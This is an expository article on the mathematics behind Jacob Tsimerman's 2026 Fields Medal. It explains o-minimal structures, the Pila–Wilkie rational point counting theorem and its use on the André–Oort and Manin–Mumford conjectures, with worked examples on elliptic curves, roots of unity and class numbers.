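# The mathematics behind Jacob Tsimerman's 2026 Fields Medal

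## The 2026 award and the mathematical ideas behind it

Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician at the University of Toronto, received one of the four 2026 Fields Medals on 23 July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years to mathematicians under 40. Most of the work behind Tsimerman's award applies o-minimality to number theory and to algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. O-minimality is a theory from mathematical logic about sets that cannot oscillate forever or break into infinitely many pieces.

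The International Mathematical Union's citation, in *Fields Medals 2026*, credits Tsimerman with helping to recast o-minimality as "a fundamental method of arithmetic and complex algebraic geometry" and with a role in proving many central conjectures. The two it names are Griffiths' conjecture on the images of period maps and the André–Oort conjecture "for Siegel modular varieties". The full André–Oort conjecture covers a wider class of spaces, the Shimura varieties, and according to the Fields Institute's *Cheers from down the hall* (2026), Tsimerman, Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar completed the proof for all of them in 2021. Pila's account of the medal work for the Congress, *On the work of Jacob Tsimerman* (2026), also describes the general proof but treats it as formally outside the citation. Duong and Sumner (2026), in *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*,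 quote a shorter version of the citation that mentions Griffiths' conjecture but not André–Oort.

Tsimerman was born in Kazan in 1988 and grew up in Israel and Toronto. He won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*, finished his first degree there in two years. He completed his doctorate at Princeton in 2011 under the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who set him to work on André–Oort and introduced him to Pila, an earlier student of Sarnak's. After a junior fellowship at Harvard, he returned to Toronto in 2014, and he spent the year before the medal at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. At the Congress, he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety.

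### Varieties, conjugates and class groups

An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations, viewed as a geometric shape. For instance, the equation $y=x^2$ gives a parabola. Every set of points is contained in a smallest variety, called its Zariski closure. The Zariski closure of the points $(n,n^2)$ with $n=1,2,3,\dots$ is this parabola, while that of the points $(n,2^n)$ is the whole plane, because no non-zero polynomial $P(x,y)$ vanishes at all of them. The terms of $P$ with the highest power of $y$, say $y^k$, together grow at least as fast as $2^{kn}$ as $n$ increases, and the remaining terms grow too slowly to cancel them.

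A set of points in a variety $V$ is Zariski-dense if no smaller variety inside $V$ contains it. On a curve that cannot be split into several curves, this means that the set is infinite. On a surface that cannot be split into several surfaces, the condition is stronger: no finite collection of curves and points on the surface contains the set. From here on, coordinates are complex numbers, so a curve has two real dimensions, and a drawing on paper shows only a slice of it.

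A complex number is algebraic if it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Its Galois conjugates are all the roots of the lowest-degree such polynomial. So $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ are conjugates, and $\sqrt[3]{2}$ has three conjugates, counting itself, two of which are not real. Any polynomial equation with rational coefficients that holds for one conjugate holds for the others. The proofs of André–Oort rely heavily on a geometric consequence of this fact. If a variety is defined by equations with rational coefficients and contains an algebraic point, it also contains the point's whole Galois orbit, which consists of all the points that the symmetries of the algebraic numbers produce from it. A variety that contains a point with 1,000 conjugates, counting itself, therefore contains the other 999. For example, the circle $x^2+y^2=3$ contains $(\sqrt2,1)$, so it also contains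 $(-\sqrt2,1)$.

For the points that matter in André–Oort, the number of conjugates is tied to an old invariant of number fields, the class group. Take the field $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-5})$, which consists of the numbers $a+b\sqrt{-5}$ with $a$ and $b$ rational. Its "integers" are those with $a$ and $b$ whole, and they do not factor uniquely:

$$6 = 2\cdot 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}).$$

None of these four factors splits further. The norm $a^2+5b^2$ is multiplicative and takes the values 4, 9, 6 and 6 on them, so a proper factor would need norm 2 or 3, values that $a^2+5b^2$ never takes.

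The class group measures this failure. An ideal is a set of integers of the field that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any integer of the field. The simplest ideals consist of the multiples of a single number. Two ideals are in the same class when multiplying one by a number of the field gives the other. Each non-zero ideal of $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-5})$ forms a lattice, a regular grid of points, in the complex plane. Up to rotation and scaling, only two grids occur, a rectangular one with basis $1,\sqrt{-5}$ and one with basis $2,\,1+\sqrt{-5}$, so the class number is 2.

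The discriminant of the field, here $-20$, measures how thinly the field's integers are spread. In a field generated by the square root of a negative number, the integers form a grid, and the absolute value of the discriminant is four times the square of the area of one grid cell. Here that area is $\sqrt5$.

### Elliptic curves and the spaces that parametrise them

An elliptic curve is the solution set of an equation $y^2=f(x)$, where $f$ is a cubic with three distinct roots, together with one point at infinity. Over the complex numbers, every elliptic curve can also be described as a torus $\mathbb{C}/\Lambda$, formed from the complex plane $\mathbb{C}$ by identifying points that differ by an element of a lattice $\Lambda$. Addition of complex numbers then gives an addition of points on the curve. Rotating or rescaling the lattice gives an isomorphic curve, so one can take $\Lambda=\mathbb{Z}+\mathbb{Z}\tau$,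 with $\tau$ in the upper half-plane $\mathbb{H}$ (the complex numbers with positive imaginary part).

Multiplication by a whole number maps any lattice into itself, and so gives a map from the elliptic curve to itself. Most elliptic curves have no other self-maps that respect addition. The curve given by the square lattice, $\tau=i$, has more, because multiplication by $i$ rotates the lattice a quarter turn onto itself. In equations, this is the map $(x,y)\mapsto(-x,iy)$ on the curve $y^2=x^3-x$. A curve with such extra maps has complex multiplication, or CM.

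Which $\tau$ allow it? Suppose that multiplication by some $\alpha$, not a whole number, sends $\mathbb{Z}+\mathbb{Z}\tau$ into itself. Then $\alpha=a+b\tau$ and $\alpha\tau=c+d\tau$ for whole numbers $a,b,c,d$, with $b\neq0$. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$b\tau^2+(a-d)\tau-c=0,$$

so $\tau$ satisfies a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients. Conversely, if $A\tau^2+B\tau+C=0$ with $A\neq0$, then $\alpha=A\tau$ works. CM curves are thus exactly those with $\tau$ quadratic over the rationals.

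A lattice has many bases, and a change of basis replaces $\tau$ by $(a\tau+b)/(c\tau+d)$, where $a,b,c,d$ are whole numbers with $ad-bc=1$. Identifying all values of $\tau$ related in this way produces a space $\mathcal{A}_1$ with one point for each isomorphism class of elliptic curves. A classical analytic function $j$ on $\mathbb{H}$ takes the same value at two points exactly when they represent the same curve, and it takes every complex value. So $\mathcal{A}_1$ is a copy of the complex line, with $j$ as its coordinate.

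The special points of $\mathcal{A}_1$ are those that represent CM curves. The square lattice sits at $j=1728$. The two lattices from $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-5})$ sit at

$$632000+282880\sqrt5\quad\text{and}\quad 632000-282880\sqrt5,$$

which are conjugates of each other. The match with the class number is no accident. As Pila recalls, the elliptic curves with a given ring of self-maps form a single Galois orbit, whose size is that of the ring's class group. A lower bound on class numbers is therefore a lower bound on how many special points come along with any one of them.

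On $\mathcal{A}_1$ itself there is nothing to conjecture, since the only varieties inside a line are finite sets of points and the line. Pairs of elliptic curves form the plane $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$, whose special points are the pairs in which both curves have CM. Horizontal and vertical lines whose fixed coordinate is a CM value, such as $x=1728$, contain infinitely many special points. So do the modular curves, one for each positive integer $N$, whose points are the pairs with one lattice sitting inside a copy of the other so that the quotient is cyclic of order $N$. The diagonal $x=y$ is the case $N=1$. Yves André proved in 1998 that no other curves in the plane contain infinitely many special points. The line $y=x+1$, for example, contains only finitely many.

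Abelian varieties are the higher-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves. An abelian variety of dimension $g$ is a quotient of $\mathbb{C}^g$ by a lattice with $2g$ generators that is also a projective variety, meaning that polynomial equations define it in projective space. For $g\geq2$ most lattices do not give a projective variety. Those that do have an additional structure called a polarisation. Simpson (2026), in *Transcending Algebraic Geometry*, explains how the polarisation lets one write the lattice in terms of a symmetric $g\times g$ complex matrix $Z$ whose imaginary part is positive definite. This matrix generalises $\tau$. A change of basis acts on it by $Z\mapsto(AZ+B)(CZ+D)^{-1}$, where $A,B,C,D$ are now blocks of an integer matrix in the symplectic group. The quotient of the space of such $Z$ by this action is the Siegel modular variety $\mathcal{A}_g$, whose points represent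 the principally polarised abelian varieties (those with a polarisation of the simplest type). Its dimension is $g(g+1)/2$, the number of free entries in a symmetric matrix. Although this construction is analytic, $\mathcal{A}_g$ is an algebraic variety, by a theorem of Satake, Baily and Borel.

The special points of $\mathcal{A}_g$ again represent abelian varieties with CM. When an abelian variety does not break up into smaller ones, CM means that its ring of self-maps spans a number field of degree $2g$, the largest degree possible.

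Shimura varieties arise when one replaces the space of matrices $Z$ with other highly symmetric complex domains and divides by a suitable discrete group. They also have special points, although these need not represent abelian varieties. A special subvariety is essentially a smaller Shimura variety inside the larger one, and special points are the zero-dimensional case. For example, the products of two elliptic curves form a special surface in the three-dimensional $\mathcal{A}_2$.

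### Periods and the Legendre family

The lattice of an elliptic curve can be computed from its equation, by integration. Consider the Legendre family

$$E_t:\quad y^2=x(x-1)(x-t),\qquad t\neq0,1.$$

For each $t$ there are two independent closed loops on the torus $E_t$. Integrating $dx/y$ around them gives two numbers, the periods of the curve. For $0<t<1$, and with suitable signs for the square roots, they are

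$$\omega_1(t)=2\int_1^\infty\!\frac{dx}{\sqrt{x(x-1)(x-t)}}=2\pi F(t),\qquad \omega_2(t)=2\int_{-\infty}^0\!\frac{dx}{\sqrt{x(x-1)(x-t)}}=2\pi i\,F(1-t),$$

where $F(t)=1+\tfrac14t+\tfrac9{64}t^2+\cdots$ is one of Gauss's hypergeometric series. The periods generate the lattice of $E_t$, and after rescaling only their ratio counts:

$$\tau(t)=\frac{\omega_2(t)}{\omega_1(t)}=i\,\frac{F(1-t)}{F(t)}.$$

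The period map of the family sends $t$ to $\tau(t)$. At $t=\tfrac12$ the numerator and denominator are equal, so $\tau=i$ and the curve has CM.

There is a catch. If $t$ travels once around 0 in the complex plane and returns to its starting place, the formula for $\tau$ returns with a different value, $\tau+2$. The curve is the same, and so is the lattice, but the loops have changed along the way and with them the basis. So the period map has many values in $\mathbb{H}$. It becomes an honest function only when one takes its values in the quotient $\mathcal{A}_1$, where $\tau$ and $\tau+2$ are the same point. Following it with $j$ gives

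$$j(\tau(t))=256\,\frac{(t^2-t+1)^3}{t^2(1-t)^2}.$$

At $t=\tfrac12$ this is 1728, as it should be. The formula is rather surprising if one looks only at $F$ and $j$, since neither satisfies any polynomial equation, yet the composite is a quotient of two polynomials.

Other families of varieties also have period maps, built from integrals over higher-dimensional cycles. The values lie in a quotient that parametrises Hodge structures. Simpson describes a Hodge structure as a lattice together with various subspaces whose coordinates are periods. Unlike $\mathcal{A}_g$, these larger quotients generally have no algebraic structure. Griffiths conjectured in 1970 that the image of the period map is still algebraic.

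### O-minimal structures

The function $j$ and the periods are too complicated for the geometry of polynomials, but the class of all analytic functions allows too much bad behaviour for general theorems to hold. In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *The Fields Medals 2026*, Tsimerman said the aim is to find a class of functions that includes the ones mathematicians use but excludes oddities such as curves that fill a square.

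Logicians had built such worlds for their own reasons. A structure on the real numbers is a choice, for every $n$, of a family of subsets of $\mathbb{R}^n$, the definable sets. The choice must satisfy some closure conditions:

- unions, intersections and complements of definable sets are definable, and so are products;
- the projection of a definable set from $\mathbb{R}^{n+1}$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$ is definable;
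- single points, the order relation $x<y$, and the graphs of addition and multiplication are definable.

A function is definable if its graph is. The conditions correspond to logical operations, with union as "or", complement as "not", and projection as "there exists". For example, projecting the circle $x^2+y^2=1$ onto the $x$-axis gives the interval $[-1,1]$, the set of $x$ for which there exists a $y$ satisfying the equation.

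The structure is **o-minimal** if every definable subset of the line $\mathbb{R}$ is a finite union of points and open intervals, where an interval may be unbounded. That is the entire definition. (Pila states it for any ordered set that is dense and has no endpoints, which the general theory needs; the applications use $\mathbb{R}$.)

This condition concerns only subsets of the line, but every slice and every projection of a definable set is also definable, so a badly behaved definable set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ tends to produce one in $\mathbb{R}$. By the Cell Decomposition Theorem, any definable set in $\mathbb{R}^n$ splits into finitely many simple pieces, called cells. It follows that a definable set has finitely many connected components, and that a definable function of one variable is differentiable except at finitely many points. If each fibre of a definable map is finite, then a single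 number bounds the size of all of them, a property that *Finiteness for self-dual classes in integral variations of Hodge structure* (2021) lists among the basic ones.

O-minimality is a property of a whole family of sets, not of a single shape. Thomas's informal test for a shape is that any straight line should meet it in finitely many points and intervals. Definable sets pass this test, but so do some sets that no o-minimal structure contains. One example is a convex polygon whose infinitely many corners converge to one point of a circle. Each line meets it in at most one segment, but its corners are definable from it, and projecting them to an axis gives an infinite set of isolated points.

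The smallest example of an o-minimal structure over the real field consists of the semialgebraic sets, those that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe. The sine function on the whole line can never join it or any other. If its graph were definable, so would be the set of its zeros,

$$\{x\in\mathbb{R}:\sin x=0\}=\{\dots,-2\pi,-\pi,0,\pi,2\pi,\dots\},$$

which is infinite and contains no interval. On a bounded interval such as $[0,100]$ only finitely many zeros remain and the objection disappears. That alone does not prove that the restricted sine is safe, since one must also control every set that logic can build from it. The guarantee comes from a theorem of Gabrielov, from which Lou van den Dries deduced that one may add all restricted analytic functions at once: functions on a closed, bounded box that extend analytically to a slightly larger box. The resulting structure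 is $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an}}$. The extension matters. On the bounded interval $(0,1)$ the function $\sin(1/x)$ still has infinitely many zeros, and it is excluded, having no analytic extension past 0.

The real exponential $e^x$ on the whole line never oscillates, and Alex Wilkie proved that adding it to the semialgebraic sets preserves o-minimality. Van den Dries and Chris Miller then combined it with the restricted analytic functions. The resulting structure, $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$, is also o-minimal, and Pila notes that it has so far been enough for every application to Shimura varieties and Hodge theory.

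The complex exponential becomes definable in $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$ when its domain is restricted. Since $e^{x+iy}=e^x(\cos y+i\sin y)$, the function on all of $\mathbb{C}$ involves the sine on the whole real line and is not definable. On the strip $0\leq y<2\pi$, it involves only a bounded piece of sine and cosine, so it is definable, and it still takes every non-zero complex value exactly once. The function $j$ also repeats its values, under the changes of basis described above, and it becomes definable when similarly restricted to a region of $\mathbb{H}$ that represents every elliptic curve.

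The theory began with a question from Alfred Tarski. He had found a procedure that decides the truth of any elementary statement about the real numbers with addition and multiplication, and he asked whether one also exists when the exponential function is included. In a paper for a 1982 logic colloquium, van den Dries identified the finiteness condition on subsets of the line as the part of Tarski's work that might carry over. Anand Pillay and Charles Steinhorn developed the condition in general and named it o-minimality (the "o" is for "order"), and with Julia Knight they proved the Cell Decomposition Theorem. Hygema gives the three the same credit in *A Notre Dame Connection to a 2026 Fields Medal*.

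Alexander Grothendieck had called for a "tame topology" without the pathologies of ordinary topology, and Simpson reports wide agreement that $\mathbb{R}_{\mathrm{an,exp}}$ or something equally flexible provides one. Pila is more reserved. Some pairs of o-minimal structures cannot both be contained in a single larger o-minimal structure, so no one structure can be the unique setting for tame topology.

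### The question behind the theorems

In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, Tsimerman said that an unexpected arithmetic phenomenon ought to have a geometric reason. Much of the medal work can be read in that spirit, as determining when a set defined by analytic functions must be algebraic and when a variety containing many special points must itself be special.

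In the examples above, the graph of $e^z$ is analytic but not algebraic, while $j(\tau(t))$ is a ratio of polynomials even though it is built from equally transcendental functions. The diagonal in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$ has infinitely many special points, but the curve $y=x+1$ has only finitely many. Proving Griffiths' conjecture means showing that the image of a period map is algebraic. In André–Oort, the variety is already algebraic, and the goal is to show that it is special if it contains a Zariski-dense set of special points. The use of o-minimality for André–Oort starts with a bound on the number of rational points that a definable set can contain.

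## How counting rational points proves theorems about special points

Pila and Alex Wilkie proved in 2006 that a definable set has few rational points outside its semialgebraic pieces. Two years later, Pila and Umberto Zannier used this bound to build a method for finding special points, which Tsimerman applied to the André–Oort conjecture. The method compares the bound with the number of conjugates of a special point. A variety that contains a special point also contains all its conjugates, and if the point's complexity is high enough, their number exceeds the bound.

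### The Pila–Wilkie theorem

The height of a fraction $a/b$ in lowest terms is $\max(|a|,|b|)$. So $1/2$ has height 2, while the nearby fraction $500/1001$ has height 1001. The height of a point with rational coordinates is the largest of the heights of its coordinates. Only finitely many rational points in $\mathbb{R}^n$ have height at most $T$, so one can count those in a given set and ask how fast the count grows with $T$.

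The segment $y=x$, $0\leq x\leq1$, contains 304,193 rational points of height up to 1,000, and the number of height up to $T$ grows like $T^2$. The graph of $y=2^x$ contains only 19 rational points of height up to 1,000, and the number grows like $\log T$. These are the points $(n,2^n)$ with $n$ from $-9$ to $9$, because $2^x$ is irrational when $x$ is rational but not an integer.

A set can be transcendental as a whole and still contain line segments or arcs of algebraic curves, with plenty of rational points on them. The theorem leaves these out. The **algebraic part** $Z^{\mathrm{alg}}$ of a set $Z\subset\mathbb{R}^n$ is the union of all connected, infinite semialgebraic subsets of $Z$. Write $N(X,T)$ for the number of rational points of height at most $T$ in a set $X$. The Pila–Wilkie theorem states that if $Z$ is definable in an o-minimal structure over the real numbers, then for every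 $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $C$ such that

$$N(Z\setminus Z^{\mathrm{alg}},\,T)\;\leq\; C\,T^{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{for all } T\geq 1.$$

The constant depends on $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on $T$.

*On the Pila-Wilkie theorem* (Bhardwaj and van den Dries, 2020) illustrates the algebraic part with the surface $z=x^y$, where $x$ and $y$ run between 1 and 2. For each rational $q$, the curve $y=q$, $z=x^q$ is semialgebraic, and these curves together make up the algebraic part. Every rational point of the surface, such as $(\tfrac{16}{9},\tfrac32,\tfrac{64}{27})$, lies on one of them, so the theorem holds trivially here. The example also shows that the algebraic part of a definable set need not be definable, because its slice at $x=\tfrac32$ has one point for each rational $y$ between 1 and 2, and this infinite set contains no interval.

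### Why the bound holds

The idea behind the proof is older than its o-minimal setting. Sarnak's questions about torsion points led Enrico Bombieri and Pila to count integer points on plane curves, and the same method works for rational points.

Suppose a piece of a plane curve is given by functions $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and that many derivatives of both functions are bounded by 1. For a fixed degree $e$, there are $D=(e+1)(e+2)/2$ monomials $x^iy^j$ of degree at most $e$. Suppose also that the curve contains $D$ rational points of height at most $T$, with parameters in an interval of length $\delta$. The values of the monomials at these points form a $D\times D$ matrix, with one row for each point. Two estimates hold for the determinant of this matrix.

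- Multiplying each row by a whole number no larger than $T^{2e}$ clears the denominators. A non-zero determinant therefore has absolute value at least $T^{-2eD}$.
- The points are close together, so the rows are nearly dependent. Taylor expansion shows that the determinant is at most a constant times $\delta^{D(D-1)/2}$.

If $\delta$ is a small enough multiple of $T^{-8/(e+3)}$, these estimates can hold together only if the determinant is zero. Since this is true for any $D$ rational points of height up to $T$ in the interval, linear algebra gives one non-zero polynomial of degree at most $e$ that vanishes at all such points in the interval. So about $T^{8/(e+3)}$ algebraic curves of degree at most $e$ cover all the rational points of height up to $T$. The exponent is 2 for straight lines ($e=1$), which is no better than counting the possible values of $x$, but it falls to $1/10$ when $e=77$.

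The proof uses o-minimality twice. First, a definable curve may have unbounded derivatives, but it can be cut into finitely many pieces that have parametrisations with bounded derivatives. Yomdin and Gromov proved this parametrisation theorem for semialgebraic sets, and Pila and Wilkie extended it to definable sets. (If a coordinate $x$ is larger than 1 in absolute value, one can replace it by $1/x$, which has the same height.) Second, if a covering curve shares no arc with $Z$, the two meet in finitely many points, and o-minimality gives one bound on the number of points for all curves of degree at most $e$. A shared arc belongs to the algebraic part of $Z$, so its points are not counted.

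In higher dimensions, hypersurfaces replace the covering curves. Their intersections with $Z$ may be infinite but have smaller dimension, and the proof is by induction. As Bhardwaj and van den Dries explain, the induction requires a single bound that holds for all the intersections, so the theorem must be proved for whole definable families.

In general, one cannot replace $T^\varepsilon$ by a power of $\log T$ for o-minimal structures. Wilkie conjectured that one can do so for sets definable from the real exponential, and Binyamini, Novikov and Zak proved this in 2024. *Counting Theorems for Algebraic Relations* (2026) summarizes the intuition behind all such results as "geometry governs arithmetic".

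### Roots of unity on a plane curve

In the 1960s Serge Lang asked which plane curves $f(x,y)=0$ contain infinitely many points whose coordinates are both roots of unity, meaning complex numbers with some positive power equal to 1. These are the torsion points of the group of pairs of non-zero complex numbers under multiplication, and they serve as its special points. An irreducible curve contains infinitely many of them only if its equation has the form $x^my^n=\zeta$ or $x^m=\zeta y^n$, with $\zeta$ a root of unity. Lang presented proofs of this by Ihara, Serre and Tate, as *A Note on Divisible Points of Curves* (2013) records, and counting rational points gives another proof.

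Suppose that $f$ is irreducible and has rational coefficients. Write $e(s)=\exp(2\pi i s)$. Every root of unity is $e(s)$ for exactly one rational $s$ with $0\leq s<1$, so the special points on the curve correspond to the rational points of

$$Z=\{(s,t)\in[0,1)^2 : f(e(s),e(t))=0\}.$$

This set is definable because it involves sine and cosine only on a bounded interval.

Let $(\zeta,\eta)$ be a special point on the curve, and let $N$ be its order, the least positive integer with $\zeta^N=\eta^N=1$. Then $\zeta=e(a/N)$ and $\eta=e(b/N)$ for some whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $N-1$, and $(a/N,b/N)$ is a point of $Z$ of height at most $N$. The conjugates of $(\zeta,\eta)$ are the $\varphi(N)$ distinct points $(\zeta^k,\eta^k)$ with $1\le k\le N$ and $k$ coprime to $N$, where $\varphi$ is Euler's function. For every $\varepsilon>0$, $\varphi(N)$ exceeds a positive constant times $N^{1-\varepsilon}$.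 Since $f$ has rational coefficients, all the conjugates lie on the curve, and each gives a rational point of $Z$ of height at most $N$.

Now assume that $Z$ contains no semialgebraic arc, and take $\varepsilon=1/10$ in the Pila–Wilkie theorem. The number $N=1{,}000{,}003$ is prime, so $\varphi(N)=1{,}000{,}002$, while $N^{1/10}$ is about 3.98. A point of order $N$ on the curve would produce about a million rational points in $Z$, but the theorem allows at most about $4C$. So the curve has no such point unless $C$ is above 250,000.

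The proof does not require knowing $C$, which depends on the curve but not on $N$. For prime $N$, the inequality $N-1\leq CN^{1/10}$ fails once $N$ is larger than roughly $C^{10/9}$, and the lower bound for $\varphi(N)$ gives a similar cut-off for composite $N$. So only finitely many orders $N$ remain, with at most $N^2$ points of each order. If the coefficients of $f$ lie in a number field of degree $d$ instead of $\mathbb{Q}$, at least $\varphi(N)/d$ of the conjugates stay on the curve, and the argument still works.

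On the line $x+y=1$ one can find the special points by hand. Let $x=p+qi$, so that $y=(1-p)-qi$. Both have absolute value 1, so $p^2=(1-p)^2$, which gives $p=\tfrac12$ and $q=\pm\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$. The two points are

$$\left(\tfrac{1+\sqrt3\,i}{2},\,\tfrac{1-\sqrt3\,i}{2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\tfrac{1-\sqrt3\,i}{2},\,\tfrac{1+\sqrt3\,i}{2}\right).$$

Their coordinates are sixth roots of unity, the points are conjugate to each other, and $\varphi(6)=2$. Upstairs, $Z$ consists of $(\tfrac16,\tfrac56)$ and $(\tfrac56,\tfrac16)$.

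Strictly speaking, this line is too easy to need a counting theorem. The equation $f(e(s),e(t))=0$ amounts to two real equations in two real unknowns, and for most curves these have finitely many solutions anyway. But on the curve $x+1/x+y+1/y=1$ the imaginary part vanishes automatically, and $Z$ is itself a curve,

$$\cos 2\pi s+\cos 2\pi t=\tfrac12 .$$

It contains the rational points $(0,\tfrac13)$, $(\tfrac16,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac1{10},\tfrac3{10})$, among others. Because it contains no semialgebraic arc, comparing the two counts shows that it has only finitely many rational points.

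The curve $xy=1$ behaves differently, since every root of unity $\zeta$ gives a special point $(\zeta,1/\zeta)$ on it. The equation $e(s)e(t)=1$ holds exactly when $s+t$ is a whole number, so $Z$ consists of the origin and the line segment $s+t=1$. The segment is semialgebraic, so it lies in the algebraic part of $Z$, where the Pila–Wilkie theorem gives no bound. For $N=1{,}000{,}003$, the segment contains all 1,000,002 points $(a/N,1-a/N)$ with $0<a<N$.

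By the Ax–Lindemann theorem, a result on functional transcendence, any semialgebraic arc upstairs lies on a line $ms+nt=c$ with $m$ and $n$ whole numbers, and the curve downstairs is $x^my^n=e(c)$. Such a curve may have no special points. For example, the curve $xy=(3+4i)/5$ has a segment upstairs, but the segment contains no rational point because $(3+4i)/5$ is not a root of unity.

### Torsion points of abelian varieties

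In *Rational points in periodic analytic sets and the Manin-Mumford conjecture*, Pila and Zannier (2008) applied this method, which Zannier had proposed, to torsion points of abelian varieties, the points with a positive multiple equal to zero. If we use the $2g$ generators of the lattice $\Lambda$ that defines the abelian variety as coordinate axes for $\mathbb{C}^g$, then $\mathbb{C}^g$ becomes $\mathbb{R}^{2g}$ and $\Lambda$ becomes the set of integer points. A torsion point of order $T$ then has rational coordinates with common denominator $T$.

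Let $X$ be a curve of genus at least 2 inside the abelian variety, with both defined over a number field. The preimage of $X$ in $\mathbb{R}^{2g}$ is a real surface $Z$ that is unchanged by integer translations, so it suffices to study $Z$ in a bounded region. Pila and Zannier proved that a semialgebraic arc in $Z$ would force $X$ to be a translate of an elliptic curve, which is impossible because $X$ has genus at least 2. The part of $Z$ in the bounded region therefore contains at most $CT^\varepsilon$ rational points with denominator $T$. David Masser had shown in 1984 that a torsion point of order $T$ has at least $cT^\rho$ conjugates, where the exponent $\rho>0$ depends only on $g$. Taking $\varepsilon<\rho$ gives a contradiction for large $T$, so $X$ contains only finitely many torsion points.

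Yuri Manin and David Mumford had conjectured this finiteness, and Michel Raynaud first proved it in 1983. Earlier proofs used the structure of the Galois group of the field that torsion points generate, whereas Pila and Zannier need only a lower bound on the number of conjugates. A weak bound is enough, with any positive $\rho$, because $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. In *O-minimality and Diophantine geometry*, his survey for the 2014 Congress, Pila lists this tolerance of weak bounds first among the reasons the counting theorem is effective in such problems.

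### Products of modular curves

To apply the method to the special points of $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$, such as $(1728,1728)$, one replaces the exponential by $j$ and the square $[0,1)^2$ by pairs of points $\tau$ from the region

$$-\tfrac12\leq \operatorname{Re}\tau<\tfrac12,\qquad |\tau|\geq1,$$

which represents every elliptic curve. The function $j$ is definable there because it has an expansion $1/q+744+196884\,q+\cdots$ in $q=e(\tau)$, and $|q|$ stays below 0.005 there, well inside the disc of convergence.

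A CM value of $\tau$ is quadratic instead of rational, so Pila extended the counting theorem to points whose coordinates are algebraic numbers of degree at most $k$. For each fixed $k$, the bound has the same form, with a constant that also depends on $k$. He then worked out the case of curves in the plane in *Rational points of definable sets and results of André-Oort-Manin-Mumford type* (2009).

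The heights are easy to bound. Let $a\tau^2+b\tau+c=0$ be the equation of $\tau$ in lowest terms, with $a>0$, and let $D=b^2-4ac$ be its discriminant. Since $\tau$ lies in the region above, $|b|\leq a\leq c$, so $|D|=4ac-b^2\geq3a^2$. The real and imaginary parts of $\tau$ are $-b/2a$ and $\sqrt{|D|}/2a$. Both have height at most $2\sqrt{|D|/3}$, using the usual extension of the height to algebraic numbers.

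The number of conjugates of $j(\tau)$ is the class number $h(D)$, for which Carl Ludwig Siegel's theorem supplies the lower bound

$$h(D)\;\geq\; c_\varepsilon\,|D|^{1/2-\varepsilon}.$$

Class numbers grow irregularly. The discriminant $-163$ still has class number 1, so its $j$-invariant, $-640320^3$, has no other conjugates. But Siegel's bound shows that class numbers eventually grow. Suppose that a curve $V$ contains a special point, and let $\Delta$ be the larger of the absolute values of the point's two discriminants. The point has at least about $\Delta^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ conjugates, and their preimages in the fundamental domain all have height at most $T=2\sqrt{\Delta/3}$. In terms of $T$, there are at least about $T^{1-2\varepsilon}$ such preimages. Much as for roots of unity, this exceeds the upper bound of $CT^\varepsilon$ when $T$ is large.

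The upper bound applies only outside the algebraic part. Pila showed that a semialgebraic arc above $V$ must come from a vertical line, a horizontal line or a modular curve contained in $V$. So if $V$ contains no special curve, it has only finitely many special points. This recovers André's 1998 theorem and makes it more uniform, since a single bound on the number of special points holds for all such curves whose equations have given degrees in $x$ and $y$ and coefficients in number fields of a given degree.

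In *O-minimality and the André-Oort conjecture for $\mathbb{C}^{n}$* (2011), Pila proved the conjecture for products of any number of modular curves. Bas Edixhoven had earlier proved it for $\mathcal{A}_1^n$ assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Fixing some coordinates at CM values and linking others in pairs by modular equations gives special subvarieties of $\mathcal{A}_1^n=\mathbb{C}^n$. By Pila's theorem, a subvariety $V$ of $\mathbb{C}^n$ contains only finitely many maximal special subvarieties, meaning those not contained in a larger one inside $V$. For example, the plane $x-y=z-1728$ in $\mathbb{C}^3$ contains the special lines given by $x=y$, $z=1728$ and by $x=z$, $y=1728$, each of which has infinitely many special points. The theorem implies that all but finitely many of the plane's special points lie on finitely many special curves.

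For such a $V$ the algebraic part is no longer empty, so Pila used a sharper form of the counting theorem. The points of height at most $T$ and bounded degree, including those in the algebraic part, lie on at most $CT^\varepsilon$ connected pieces called blocks, and a block looks semialgebraic near most of its points. A special point with large $\Delta$ has many more conjugates than there are blocks, so some block contains several conjugates and has positive dimension. By Ax–Lindemann, a positive-dimensional special subvariety of $V$ then passes through at least one conjugate. Galois symmetries send special subvarieties to special subvarieties and, if $V$ has rational coefficients, keep them inside $V$, so one of the symmetries gives a positive-dimensional special subvariety of $V$ through the original point. Therefore all but finitely many special points of $V$ lie on such subvarieties.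 These come in finitely many families, whose parameters are again points in a product of modular curves, and induction on dimension completes the proof.

These arguments proved finiteness but gave no way to compute the finite list. *Density of algebraic points on Noetherian varieties* (2017) identifies two obstacles to computing it: the constant in the Pila–Wilkie bound and the lower bounds for Galois orbits. For CM $j$-invariants, the second obstacle was the constant in Siegel's theorem, which nobody could compute because a Landau–Siegel zero might exist. This is a zero of an $L$-function very close to 1, and it would allow an imaginary quadratic field to have an abnormally small class number. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, recalls the connection with the tenth discriminant problem, which asked whether there is a tenth imaginary quadratic field of class number 1.

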